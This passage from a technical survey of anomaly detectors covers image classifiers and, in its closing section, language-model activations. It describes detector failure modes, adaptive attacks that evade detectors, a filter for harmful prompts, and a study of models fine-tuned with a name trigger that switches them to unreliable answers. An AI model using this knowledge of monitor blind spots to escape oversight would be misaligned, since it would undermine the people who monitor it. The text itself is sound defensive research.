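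*READ* combines both kinds of evidence. Jiang and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and train an autoencoder beside it. They don't compare the original and rebuilt images pixel by pixel. They run both through the classifier and measure how far apart their late activations are. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations, $\mu_c$ is the centre of class $c$ and $d$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance, the score is:

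$$s(x)=\min_c d\big(h(x),\mu_c\big)+\lambda\,d\big(h(x),h(\hat x)\big)$$

With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and nine OOD datasets, the averages before any further adjustment were:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest class | 46.3% | 90.2% |
| Reconstruction | 55.3% | 75.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 90.8% |

Reconstruction was the weaker signal, but adding it to the other signal still removed almost a fifth of the accepted OOD images. Jiang and colleagues then repeated the test with a classifier they had retrained to make distances to class centres more informative. With this classifier, distance alone had an FPR95 of 13.7%, and adding reconstruction lowered it only to 12.4%. So the autoencoder seems to help less as the classifier's features improve.

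Two adjustments produce the headline results for the unchanged classifier, together lowering FPR95 to 28.5%. One is ODIN's pixel shift, and the other sets $\lambda$ by how well the image compresses. Reconstruction error gets half weight for images within the middle 90% of the training data's complexity and full weight for simpler or more complex images. The text reports a 5.6-point gain from the complexity rule, but the ablation table shows a gain of 4.3 points without the pixel shift and 1.4 with it.

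The best competing method in that test, the energy score, had an FPR95 of 38.3%, almost 10 points higher than READ's. Most of this lead comes from resized image sets, whose artefacts make detection easier. Without resized TinyImageNet, resized LSUN and iSUN (which comes from the same release), the average FPR95 is 37.1% for READ and 39.5% for the energy score.

READ did worst where the new objects most resembled the old ones. When the abnormal images came from CIFAR-100, it accepted 76.5% of them, compared with 62.9% for MSP and 50.5% for the energy score. When CIFAR-100 supplied the normal images instead, it accepted 95.0% of the abnormal ones, as a random detector would. (The table gives an AUROC of 69.3% for that pair, but the average printed below it implies about 59%.) An autoencoder that reconstructs any ordinary small photograph well does little to separate these datasets, and the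 complexity rule halves its contribution.

The gap between the two approaches is smaller on data other than images. In Hinkamp and colleagues' tests on tabular data, an autoencoder performed almost as well as RangeAD. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that normalizing flows trained on tabular data assigned higher likelihood to normal data than to anomalous data. They point out that a table column is a fairly high-level feature, unlike a single pixel, which has almost no meaning by itself.

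### Errors on familiar images, and driving

Xiao and colleagues compared SelfChecker, which checks whether a network's layers agree with its final prediction, with SelfOracle, an input-level detector that Stocco and colleagues designed for self-driving cars. The version of SelfOracle in this comparison raises an alarm when a variational autoencoder reconstructs the input with a large error. Across ten combinations of image dataset and classifier, SelfOracle raised an alarm on 10.65% of wrong predictions, compared with 60.56% for SelfChecker. SelfOracle also flagged about 5.3% of correct predictions, so its alarms were only weakly related to errors.

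This test puts SelfOracle at a disadvantage. The wrong predictions were on ordinary test images, which an autoencoder should reconstruct well. SelfOracle is also designed for video, where consecutive frames differ little, but here it received unrelated images. The result still shows that a classifier can get a normal-looking input wrong, and that a detector that doesn't use the classifier will usually miss such errors.

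The two detectors' results were much closer on driving data that SelfOracle's own designers had released. Both monitored networks that choose a steering angle and used thresholds that should flag about 5% of normal data.

| Steering network | Detector | Anomalies caught | Normal cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | SelfOracle | 76.85% | 7.29% |
| DAVE-2 | SelfChecker | 99.01% | 9.37% |
| Chauffeur | SelfOracle | 81.15% | 4.77% |
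| Chauffeur | SelfChecker | 93.44% | 4.56% |

For DAVE-2, SelfChecker caught 201 of the 203 anomalies and SelfOracle caught 156. The published rates imply roughly 400 false alarms for SelfChecker and 310 for SelfOracle. About a third of each detector's alarms were therefore correct, and SelfChecker's advantage on DAVE-2 may partly reflect a more sensitive threshold. On Chauffeur, SelfChecker caught more anomalies and raised fewer false alarms. The driving version of SelfChecker flags low density rather than disagreement, so both detectors measure how closely an input resembles the training data, SelfChecker using the network's activations and SelfOracle using the image. Xiao and colleagues ran each driving experiment only once.

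### Results for corruptions

None of these comparisons includes corrupted photographs of known classes. Cottier and Jiang et al. both used artificially altered images to tune their methods, but tested them on new classes or other datasets.

How well a likelihood detector handles corrupted images probably depends heavily on the kind of corruption. Fog and fading reduce contrast, and Nalisnick and colleagues found that lower contrast raises the likelihood. Blur makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so on Kirichenko and colleagues' account it should also raise the likelihood. Sensor noise makes pixels harder to predict and should lower it. An uncorrected likelihood detector would then catch a noisy photograph but score a foggy one as more normal than a clear one. Flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones would help, but the detector would then flag foggy photographs and images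 of house numbers for the same reason and could not tell them apart.

Detectors that read the protected network can also fail. Cottier's Tiny ImageNet classifiers often assigned higher confidence to noise than to real photographs, so MSP had an AUROC of only 45.0% for Gaussian noise and 42.9% for another type of noise. Guglielmo and Masana's good results on foggy images depended on an oracle. We can't say which approach handles corruption best without a test that runs a flow, an autoencoder and a realistic activation-based detector on the same corrupted images.

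### Results for adversarial images

Adversarial changes can leave traces in the fine statistics of an image's pixels. *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares a detector based on such traces with two that use activations. The pixel detector, the Spatial Rich Model (SRM), comes from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in pictures. It feeds a large set of hand-designed statistics about neighbouring pixels to a classifier. The activation-based detectors are Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis method and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how the distances to an input's nearest neighbours grow. The attackers had no knowledge of the detectors. The table gives detection accuracy in per cent.

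| Attack | ImageNet: SRM | ImageNet: Mahalanobis | ImageNet: LID | Caltech-256: SRM | Caltech-256: Mahalanobis | Caltech-256: LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 53.39 | 66.38 | 59.67 | 82.82 | 80.61 | 73.94 |
| Elastic-net | 74.82 | 68.70 | 60.88 | 83.48 | 74.08 | 71.42 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 87.24 | 68.87 | 64.25 | 97.59 | 73.24 | 70.29 |
| DDN | 65.62 | 68.52 | 61.41 | 78.10 | 74.19 | 69.49 |
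| PGD | 99.68 | 99.55 | 99.21 | 99.78 | 99.97 | 97.13 |

The pixel detector beat the Mahalanobis method in seven of the ten comparisons, by more than 18 points on both sets of Carlini–Wagner images. It did much worse on SparseFool and DDN, two attacks that make very slight changes, when the images came from ImageNet. Adversarial images are therefore the only category here in which using the input often worked better than using the activations. Both activation-based detectors are early, and neither has convolutional layers to look for local patterns in the activations, as Metzen and colleagues' detector does.

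Chen and colleagues noticed that attacks with very small changes tend to produce low-confidence predictions, because they stop as soon as the label flips. Their detector, PACA, is based on this observation. It adds the scores of two convolutional networks, one that takes the image as input and one that takes a map of how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's confidence. Computing the map requires a backward pass through the classifier.

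| Version of PACA | DDN | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 76.19% | 92.16% |
| Confidence map only | 91.07% | 68.47% |
| Both | 91.47% | 96.05% |

Each half almost completely compensates for the other's weakness, which is much stronger evidence for combining the approaches than READ provides. The image half's design also matters. It avoids average pooling in its early layers, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes faint noise, and it uses shortcut connections to carry that noise to later layers. Without the shortcuts, accuracy on Carlini–Wagner images fell from 96.05% to 66.35%.

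When trained on one attack and tested on another, SRM often scored around 50%, no better than guessing. PACA transferred better, especially when trained on SparseFool or the elastic-net attack. Chen and colleagues also tested a modified Carlini–Wagner attack that targeted PACA and the classifier together. Its success rate on ImageNet was 7.0%, compared with 77.8% for the original attack on the classifier alone, and its changes to the image were about 11% larger. They tried only one adaptive attack, so a stronger one might succeed more often.

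### Cost, access and independence

Input-level detectors aren't consistently slower or faster than activation-based ones, and speed depends more on the particular calculation than on where the detector reads. With the image classifiers, SelfOracle, which is input-level, took 1 to 2 milliseconds per picture, while SelfChecker, which is activation-based, took 26 to 43. On driving data they took about 44 and 65 milliseconds respectively, partly because an alarm there requires 32 frames. But RangeAD, which reuses values that the network computes anyway, was far faster than an autoencoder. In Cottier's benchmark, the Gaussian mixture took 1.6 seconds to score a CIFAR-10 test set, while MSP took a tenth of a millisecond once the classifier had run.

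Most input-level detectors take more training than activation-based ones because they have to learn about images from scratch. Jiang and colleagues trained READ's autoencoder for 2,000 passes through the data, ten times as many as their retrained classifier needed. Activation-based detectors start from features that a network has already learned, and a method such as Prototype Fusion needs only a small share of the training images. However, a flow or an autoencoder can learn from unlabelled images, while methods that measure the distance to class centres need labels.

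The choice often depends on access to the network. SelfChecker and most other activation-based detectors need to read the hidden layers, which Xiao and colleagues list as a limitation. Someone who uses a classifier through a company's web service usually can't do this. An input-level detector needs only the inputs and a collection of normal examples. It can also protect several networks that receive the same images, and it doesn't need refitting when one of them changes. READ and PACA lose these advantages because they use the classifier's activations or gradients.

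An input-level detector can also be more independent, since a separate model may not fail on the same inputs as the network it protects. READ loses part of this advantage too, because it compares the classifier's activations for the original and reconstructed images. If those activations are the same, the reconstruction term is zero, however different the pixels are.

The SelfOracle results show that a detector built independently of the classifier can't identify which unusual images the classifier handles well, or which ordinary ones it gets wrong. Such a detector can also fail on plain and low-contrast images. Adding a second detector helps only to the extent that the two make mistakes on different inputs, as the two halves of PACA did. A designer can check this before using both by setting them to the same false-alarm rate and counting how many abnormal inputs one catches that the other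 misses.

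## Where activation-based detectors fail

Activation-based detectors depend on the network preserving whatever makes an unfamiliar input unusual. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because a classifier only has to tell its own classes apart. Later studies found that the problem is especially severe in networks trained on one narrow kind of image. Detection also depends on how the classifier was trained and which part of the image it uses.

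### Two classes and an airplane

Suppose two numbers are enough to describe any photograph. The first, $u$, measures how pointed the outline is, and equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The second, $v$, measures how much bare metal is visible, and equals 0 for both. A tiny network computes one activation from them and predicts "cat" if it is positive:

$$h=au+bv$$

Because $v$ is 0 in every training image, the weight $b$ has no effect on the classification loss. Designers usually add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which shrinks $b$ towards zero. An airplane with a pointed tail and plenty of metal has $u=1$ and $v=1$, so its activation is $a+b$. Once $b$ has shrunk to zero, this equals the activation of a cat. No detector that uses $h$ can then tell the airplane from a cat, although $v$ alone separates it from every cat and dog.

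Small changes to the example could make the airplane detectable. Without weight decay, $b$ would keep its random starting value, and the airplane might stand out by luck. Even with weight decay, a rounder airplane with $u=0$ would have an activation of 0, halfway between the cats and the dogs. The argument therefore shows only that detection can fail, which is compatible with good results on many benchmarks.

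Li and colleagues produced the failure in a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks). The network classified these with 95% accuracy, but when it was shown dogs, their activations overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Separating cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

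### Too many directions to choose from

Li and colleagues also ran a larger test with four ImageNet classifiers and three OOD datasets. For each combination, they trained a linear classifier to separate the penultimate-layer activations of normal images from those of OOD images, then tested it on held-out images from the same two datasets. Even with these ideal training examples, the linear classifier couldn't clearly separate the harder OOD images from normal ones. A detector with a curved boundary might do better, so Li and colleagues overstate the result when they call the remaining error irreducible.

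Noise made detection harder, as did overlapping activations. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, on the normal and OOD activations together. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. Discarding the other directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, which means that many of them had only been adding noise.

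A designer without OOD data can't make this selection, and directions selected for one kind of OOD image may not suit another. With a small vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes, improved detection of those classes but worsened detection of textures and nature photographs.

A more accurate model of the normal activations doesn't solve this problem. Li and colleagues give an example in which one activation has a mean of 0 for normal inputs and 2 for OOD inputs, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A detector that models the normal distribution exactly scores an input by its distance from 0 and has an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model that places the normal mean far below 0 gives higher scores to higher activations, and its AUROC is 0.92. The accurate model does worse because it gives −2 the same score as 2, although OOD inputs rarely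 produce −2.

The same conflict between fitting normal activations and detecting OOD images appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When researchers gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, the fit got worse but detection improved at every step. Likelihoods computed from pixels can fail for a similar reason, because even a good model of normal data contains no information about the alternatives.

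### Early layers, self-supervised networks and examples of anomalies

The argument is weaker for early layers, because a difference between cats and dogs that is missing from the penultimate activations may still be present in earlier ones. But early layers have many more activations, most of them irrelevant to whether the object is new, so choosing the right directions is harder. This fits the mixed results from combining layers, which helped with digits and textures but often not with new classes similar to the old ones.

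Self-supervised networks such as DINOv2 learn without class labels, so their features aren't limited to what separates a few classes. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, the linear classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 95%. The best of six ordinary detectors did worse, and choosing directions with access to the OOD images closed much of the gap between the two. Broader training therefore reduces the overlap between normal and OOD activations, but a designer still can't tell which features will matter.

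Training a detector on anomalies works only if the examples are representative. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards, porcupines, and a third class for everything else, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of the third class. It assigned bottles and cans to the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups. Supervised detectors on frozen networks also transferred poorly to kinds of anomaly they hadn't been trained on.

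Outlier Exposure, which retrains the network itself, improved detection on most of the new-class datasets tested. But on CIFAR-10 images with covariate shift, the retrained network's accuracy was more than 10% lower than an ordinary network's. This training may therefore do more harm than good in a system that should still classify a blurry photo of a dog correctly.

### Networks trained on a single domain

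The tiny network ignored metal because no training image contained any. The same can happen to every feature that a whole training set has in common. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, study classifiers trained on a single domain, such as satellite pictures or microscope images of colon tissue. They divide an image $x$ into class features $x_y$, which distinguish one tissue type from another, and domain features $x_d$, which distinguish microscope images from other pictures. They assume that the two are independent and that training minimises this quantity:

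$$\mathcal L=I(x;z)-\beta I(z;y)$$

Here $z$ is the list of activations, $y$ is the class, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term raises the loss when the activations keep information about the image, and the second lowers it when they keep information about the class. Domain features don't help to predict the class, so keeping them only raises the loss. Yang and colleagues prove that any solution that minimises $\mathcal L$ and keeps everything needed to predict the class must have $I(x_d;z)=0$.

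They call this collapse inevitable, but the proof doesn't establish that for real networks. Ordinary training only approximates this objective, and they accept that complete compression may not happen in practice. Also, even if a network keeps no information about the domain features of its training images, that doesn't determine how it responds to foreign images. In the airplane example, $v$ is always 0 in training, so $h$ contains no information about $v$ for any value of $b$, yet the airplane stands out clearly if $b$ is large.

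The experiments show that collapse is a practical problem even if it isn't inevitable. Yang and colleagues tested detectors on images that a person would recognise as foreign at once, such as handwritten digits shown to a colon-tissue classifier. They treat OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of normal images flagged. Averaged over ten single-domain datasets, a ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 38.9% with MSP and 16.2% with the Mahalanobis distance. (The abstract gives 53% for digits shown to a model trained on medical images. In the results, 53% is the colon classifier's average over eight foreign datasets, and the figure for digits alone is 38.2%.)

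One remedy is to check an image's domain first, using a copy of DINOv2 that has not been trained on the task. This filter rejects an image if it is further from the training set in DINOv2's activation space than 99% of the training images are. The remaining images go to an ordinary detector that reads the classifier's activations. Adding the filter to a nearest-neighbour detector cut FPR95 from 25.8% to 2.5% on images from other domains, but left it at about 64% on unseen classes from the same domain. The filter is an input-level detector because it doesn't read the classifier's activations.

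DINOv2's training images were so varied that they may have included pictures like the foreign ones. Yang and colleagues added chest X-rays to the test because they expected medical images to be new to DINOv2. Its features still separated colon tissue from the X-rays, with an FPR95 of 0.1%. The filter was much less effective with photographs of rocks because odd training images, such as one of a marble countertop, made its threshold very loose. FPR95 for the rocks was 52.5%, and it fell to 27.9% when the researchers tightened the cut-off from 99% to 98%.

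### Retraining with a teacher

A second network makes the system slower, so the same group looked for a way to build its knowledge into the classifier. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, first measure the collapse by the effective rank of the activations. If $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance in direction $i$, the effective rank is:

$$r=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\hat\lambda_i\log\hat\lambda_i\Big)$$

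If five directions share the variance equally, the effective rank $r$ is 5. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate activations, but after training on six types of colon tissue, their effective rank was 5.2. In six of eight datasets, the effective rank was close to the number of classes. It was much higher for rocks and household waste, whose images vary a lot within each class.

Collapse leaves the difference between foreign and normal images mostly in directions where normal activations barely vary. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the normal variance, so it should detect such differences well. But designers often add a small constant $\lambda$ to every variance to keep the calculation stable, and this can hide the differences. A difference $\delta$ in a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ then adds $\delta^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$ to the squared distance. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\sigma^2=0.000001$,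 it adds 100 if $\lambda$ is zero, but only about 0.01 if $\lambda$ is 0.01.

In 28 of 30 runs on the six collapsed datasets, Yang and colleagues also found that foreign images had more activation outside the main directions, on average, than normal images did. Training had evidently weakened the domain information without removing it, which may be why the Mahalanobis distance did better than MSP.

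Their teacher-guided training tries to strengthen this signal:

1. Run each training image through a frozen DINOv2, the teacher, to get its features $u(x)$.
2. Subtract the average $\mu$ and remove the directions that separate the class averages. If $P$ projects onto those directions, the remainder is $u_{\text{dom}}(x)=(I-P)(u(x)-\mu)$.
3. Train the classifier as usual, but add a small network $g$ that has to predict this remainder from the classifier's activations $z$.
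4. After training, discard the teacher and the small network.

The training loss is:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\big(1-\cos(g(z),u_{\text{dom}}(x))\big)$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ weights the second term. The classifier can reduce that term only by keeping features that its own classes don't require. The table gives FPR95 for the Mahalanobis distance, averaged over eight datasets. FPR95 is again the percentage of normal images flagged.

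| Activations used | Foreign domains | Unseen classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.55 | 70.12 |
| ResNet-50, teacher-guided training | 13.94 | 59.07 |
| DINOv2 alone | 1.09 | 81.21 |

Teacher-guided training improved both results, but on foreign domains it remained far behind the teacher itself. Keeping DINOv2 as a separate filter is therefore probably better when there is enough compute to run it. The filter also works with a frozen network, whereas teacher-guided training has to change the classifier's weights. Teacher-guided training raised average accuracy slightly but lowered accuracy on yoga poses by 4.1 points. When the classifier was itself a fine-tuned DINOv2, FPR95 on foreign domains fell only from 22.30% to 21.46%.

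Neither method does well with a new class from the same domain. After teacher-guided training, a detector that caught 95% of unseen classes would still flag more than half of the normal images. Yang and colleagues describe this problem as largely unsolved.

### The Invisible Gorilla Effect

Even within a single domain, detectors can miss an unfamiliar mark because of its colour. Anthony and colleagues found that detectors were better at catching unfamiliar marks that resembled the part of the image the classifier needed for its task. They called this the "Invisible Gorilla Effect", after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

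In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where they appear as bright regions, and then added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 6.31% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When the researchers darkened the hearts and trained new classifiers on the altered images, the AUROC was instead 4.28% lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest. Only the brightness of the heart had changed, so the classifier's task must have influenced which squares the detector caught.

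They then tested 40 detectors on photographs of skin lesions that contained ink marks or colour charts. Most detectors did worse when the marks were a different colour from the reddish-brown lesions, such as green or black. AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points for detectors that read hidden layers and 1.5 points for those that use the penultimate layer or the output. The same pattern appeared when they recoloured the charts, so other differences between the photographs didn't cause it.

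Input-level detectors were affected too, dropping 6.8 points on average, though the drop varied widely. One of them, which scored images by how well a diffusion model rebuilt them, was the only detector of the 40 with no drop in any of the three lesion tests.

A detector whose performance drops sharply can still be the better choice. On photographs of pills with ink marks, a nearest-neighbour detector fell from 93.33% to 86.15% when the ink no longer resembled the pill, while MSP stayed at about 78%. But on metal nuts, the nearest-neighbour detector fell from 71.02% to 36.93%, below MSP's 45.34%. Each of these tests had fewer than 20 images with ink, so the exact figures are uncertain.

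Colour differences between the marks tended to lie in directions where normal activations already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance discounts those directions, which Anthony and colleagues suggest is the cause of the failure. This could explain why an unusual colour adds little to the score, but not why a familiar colour often adds more. The correlation between a direction's variance and its sensitivity to colour was also only moderate (0.47).

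To reduce the effect, the researchers found the five directions that best separated similar from dissimilar colours and removed them before computing the score. Removing directions found using the colour charts also narrowed the gap on ink marks for several detectors. However, this method required examples of the artefacts, and both kinds differed in colour. Randomly changing the colours of training images worked less consistently, and strong changes lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

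The ink marks that the detector misses can affect diagnosis. The skin-lesion classifier's accuracy was 20 percentage points lower on images with purple ink than on normal ones, and 9 points lower on images with black ink. A test set with only red ink would make the detector look safer than it is.

### The same detector on differently trained networks

Researchers usually test a new detector on networks trained in a standard way. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) instead tests 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. The networks differ only in their training recipe, for example in how the training images were altered or how long training lasted.

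Higher classifier accuracy did not always make OOD inputs easier to detect. Average AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to the original training recipe's 76.19% (correlation 0.38), but above that level the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). Some modern recipes blend training images, which improves accuracy but compresses the activations and narrows the range of the highest logits, so normal and OOD inputs overlap more.

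Which detector worked best depended heavily on the training recipe. The type of OOD image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either the network or the detector alone. Several detectors, including ReAct and SCALE, which rescales activations, did best or nearly best on the original recipe. They probably suit the activation patterns of the networks their designers developed them on.

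SCALE still had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21. The Gram-matrix detector, which reads both early and late layers, had an average rank of 6.54 and varied less from one network to another. On average, its AUROC was only 1.74% lower than on the original network. This supports reading early layers, though Krumpl and colleagues also credit the detector's use of statistics that depend little on the activations' absolute size. fDBD was also steady, but it measures distances to class boundaries and doesn't read early layers.

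The same experiments also show which detectors confuse unfamiliar images with ordinary mistakes. The table gives AUROC in per cent across the 56 networks.

| Detector | Normal images: right or wrong prediction | OOD against correctly classified images | OOD against misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.75 | 90.72 | 67.70 |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.15 | 89.13 | 83.96 |
| Gram matrices | 50.03 | 89.67 | 89.66 |

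MSP often flagged misclassified in-distribution images as OOD. The Gram-matrix detector didn't, but it was no better than chance at detecting misclassifications. This is surprising because it compares each image with the normal ranges for the predicted class, so one might expect a wrong prediction to raise the score. A system that needs to catch both OOD images and misclassifications may need two detectors.

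Which detector works best also depends on the network's architecture. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 detectors on VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned vision transformers. On VGG-13, scores based on logits did best when the OOD images were close to the training data, and scores based on class centres and boundaries became more competitive as the images became less similar to it. On the transformers, the best detectors more often measured how much of an activation vector lies outside the main directions of the normal data.

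They connect this difference to neural collapse, in which each class's activations cluster tightly around their average and the averages line up with the final layer's weights. Collapse was strong in VGG-13 and weak in the transformers. A tight cluster gives a detector a clear centre from which to measure distance, so collapse can help detect some OOD images, even though it hides domain information in single-domain networks.

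This suggests that a designer could choose a detector by measuring collapse, without any OOD images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a model on VGG-13 networks to predict a shortlist of good detectors from eight measurements of collapse, then applied it to ResNet-18 networks. They measured the performance gap between the best detector on each shortlist and the best of all 22. This gap was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector used in every case.

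That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because each shortlist contained about eight detectors and counted as successful if any one of them did well. The designer would still have to pick one of the eight. The shortfall for predicted shortlists was smaller than for random shortlists of the same size, by 36% on the nearest OOD images and 65% on the farthest. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones, so the method currently seems useful only for convolutional networks similar to those it was trained on.

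### Attackers who know about the detector

Attackers who know how a detector works can often defeat it. Detection rates measured on attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector, such as the high rates Metzen and colleagues reported, therefore show protection only against attackers who don't know about it or don't adapt to it, so they can't establish that the system is secure.

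## Detectors on the activations of language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations for each token at each layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer, produces about 13 million numbers for a prompt of 100 tokens. A detector's designer must therefore choose which tokens to use as well as which layers. Some designers use only the last token of the prompt, because its activations can reflect all the tokens before it. Others average the activations over the prompt or use the highest-scoring part.

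"In-distribution" is also harder to define for a general-purpose assistant. Jelenić and colleagues could test BLOOD on text because they had fine-tuned each model for a single task, such as sorting product reviews. An assistant is trained on such broad data that few prompts are clearly out-of-distribution. The detector's designer has to pick a narrower reference set, such as ordinary requests for help, and measure how far a new prompt is from it.

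An anomaly can also lie in how the model processes a prompt that looks ordinary. For example, a model might answer arithmetic questions correctly unless they contain a certain kind of name. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduced, is the problem of flagging such cases from the model's internal activity without knowing the trigger in advance.

### Rejecting unusual requests

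An early request filter appears in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had one collection of ordinary requests for help and another in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers. They fitted the filter to the helpful requests only. At one layer, they computed the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations, and scored a new prompt by the difference between two squared Mahalanobis distances:

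$$s(x)=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)-(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

$\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ keeps the variance of each activation but drops the correlations between them. Subtracting the second distance therefore discounts activations that are unusual individually and emphasises unusual combinations. For example, if two activations have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, a prompt with the values 1 and 1 scores $1.05-2=-0.95$, while one with the values 1 and −1 scores $20-2=18$, although each of its activations is just as close to its mean.

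The filter worked better on larger models, and best at their middle layers. With a model of 52 billion parameters, the AUROC for telling harmful prompts from helpful ones was about 0.85. Adding ten harmful prompts to the training data raised it to 0.94. With the same ten prompts, a model 4,000 times smaller (13 million parameters) reached 0.86, about the same as the larger model without them.

Bai and colleagues argue that a filter fitted only to helpful requests could also catch strange or off-topic ones, but they tested it only on harmful ones. Since the crowdworkers had different tasks for the helpful and harmful collections, the filter may also have detected differences in subject or tone that have little to do with harm.

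### Alice and Bob

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) built an artificial case in which the anomaly is a change in the model's behaviour. They fine-tuned the small open models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on yes-or-no questions about topics such as arithmetic, city populations and science. Each model learns to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it mentions Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so a wrong answer doesn't define a Bob prompt.

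In an earlier version of the experiment, a detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95. But as EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, points out in a first blog update, it could have succeeded just by noticing the name. The newer version uses 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones:

1. Fine-tune the model on both kinds of prompt.
2. Set aside trusted examples, which are questions from the easiest quarter with four of the Alice-like names.
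3. Fit the detector to the model's activations, or other internal features, on the trusted examples.
4. Test it on questions from the hardest quarter, with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones.

The normal test prompts thus also differ from the trusted ones. The detector has to flag prompts that name Bob without flagging normal prompts for their harder questions or new names. With the extra names, detection got worse or stayed the same on every task but one.

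Johnston and colleagues call this the online setting. In their offline setting, the detector also receives the test prompts without labels, as it might when someone reviews a batch of past conversations.

### What the detectors measured

Most of the detectors combine a set of features with a scoring rule. The simplest features are the activations themselves. A sparse autoencoder converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in which each entry is meant to correspond to a separate concept. The researchers also tried transforming the activations with a normalizing flow.

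Attribution features measure effects instead. Let $m$ be the gap between the model's logits for "yes" and "no", and let $o_h$ be the output of attention head $h$, one of the components that move information between tokens. Attribution patching estimates how much the gap would change if the head's output were its average, $\bar o_h$:

$$\Delta m\approx(\bar o_h-o_h)^{\top}\frac{\partial m}{\partial o_h}$$

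A model might compute both Alice's and Bob's answers for every prompt and choose between them at the end. Its activations could then look much the same in both contexts, even though changing a particular attention head would have different effects. A variant called probe shift measures how much these changes affect a small classifier that predicts the model's answer from an inner layer.

The main scoring rules are the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how densely trusted examples surround a new point with how densely they surround its neighbours. Quantum entropy, the best-performing offline rule, gives extra weight to directions in which the test prompts vary much more than the trusted ones. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the tasks.

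| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | LOF | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution | LOF | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift | LOF | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Count of features new to the test | – | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis | – | 0.737 |
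| Activations (offline) | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Two other methods did badly on Mistral. A probe trained to separate common misconceptions from true statements scored 0.642, and a measure of how far a leading rephrasing shifted the answer scored 0.506. Johnston and colleagues also tried Bai and colleagues' score in preliminary tests but dropped it because the ordinary Mahalanobis distance did better.

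The ranking of the leading online methods on Mistral is weak evidence about which is better. EleutherAI's first update reports 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations and the later paper reports 0.816, a difference larger than the gaps between the top methods.

### Results by task

Performance varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table covers the online detectors, with each detector's scores combined across layers. "Best" is the highest AUROC that any of them reached, which is optimistic because the detector is picked after seeing the results.

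| Task | Mean, Mistral | Mean, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
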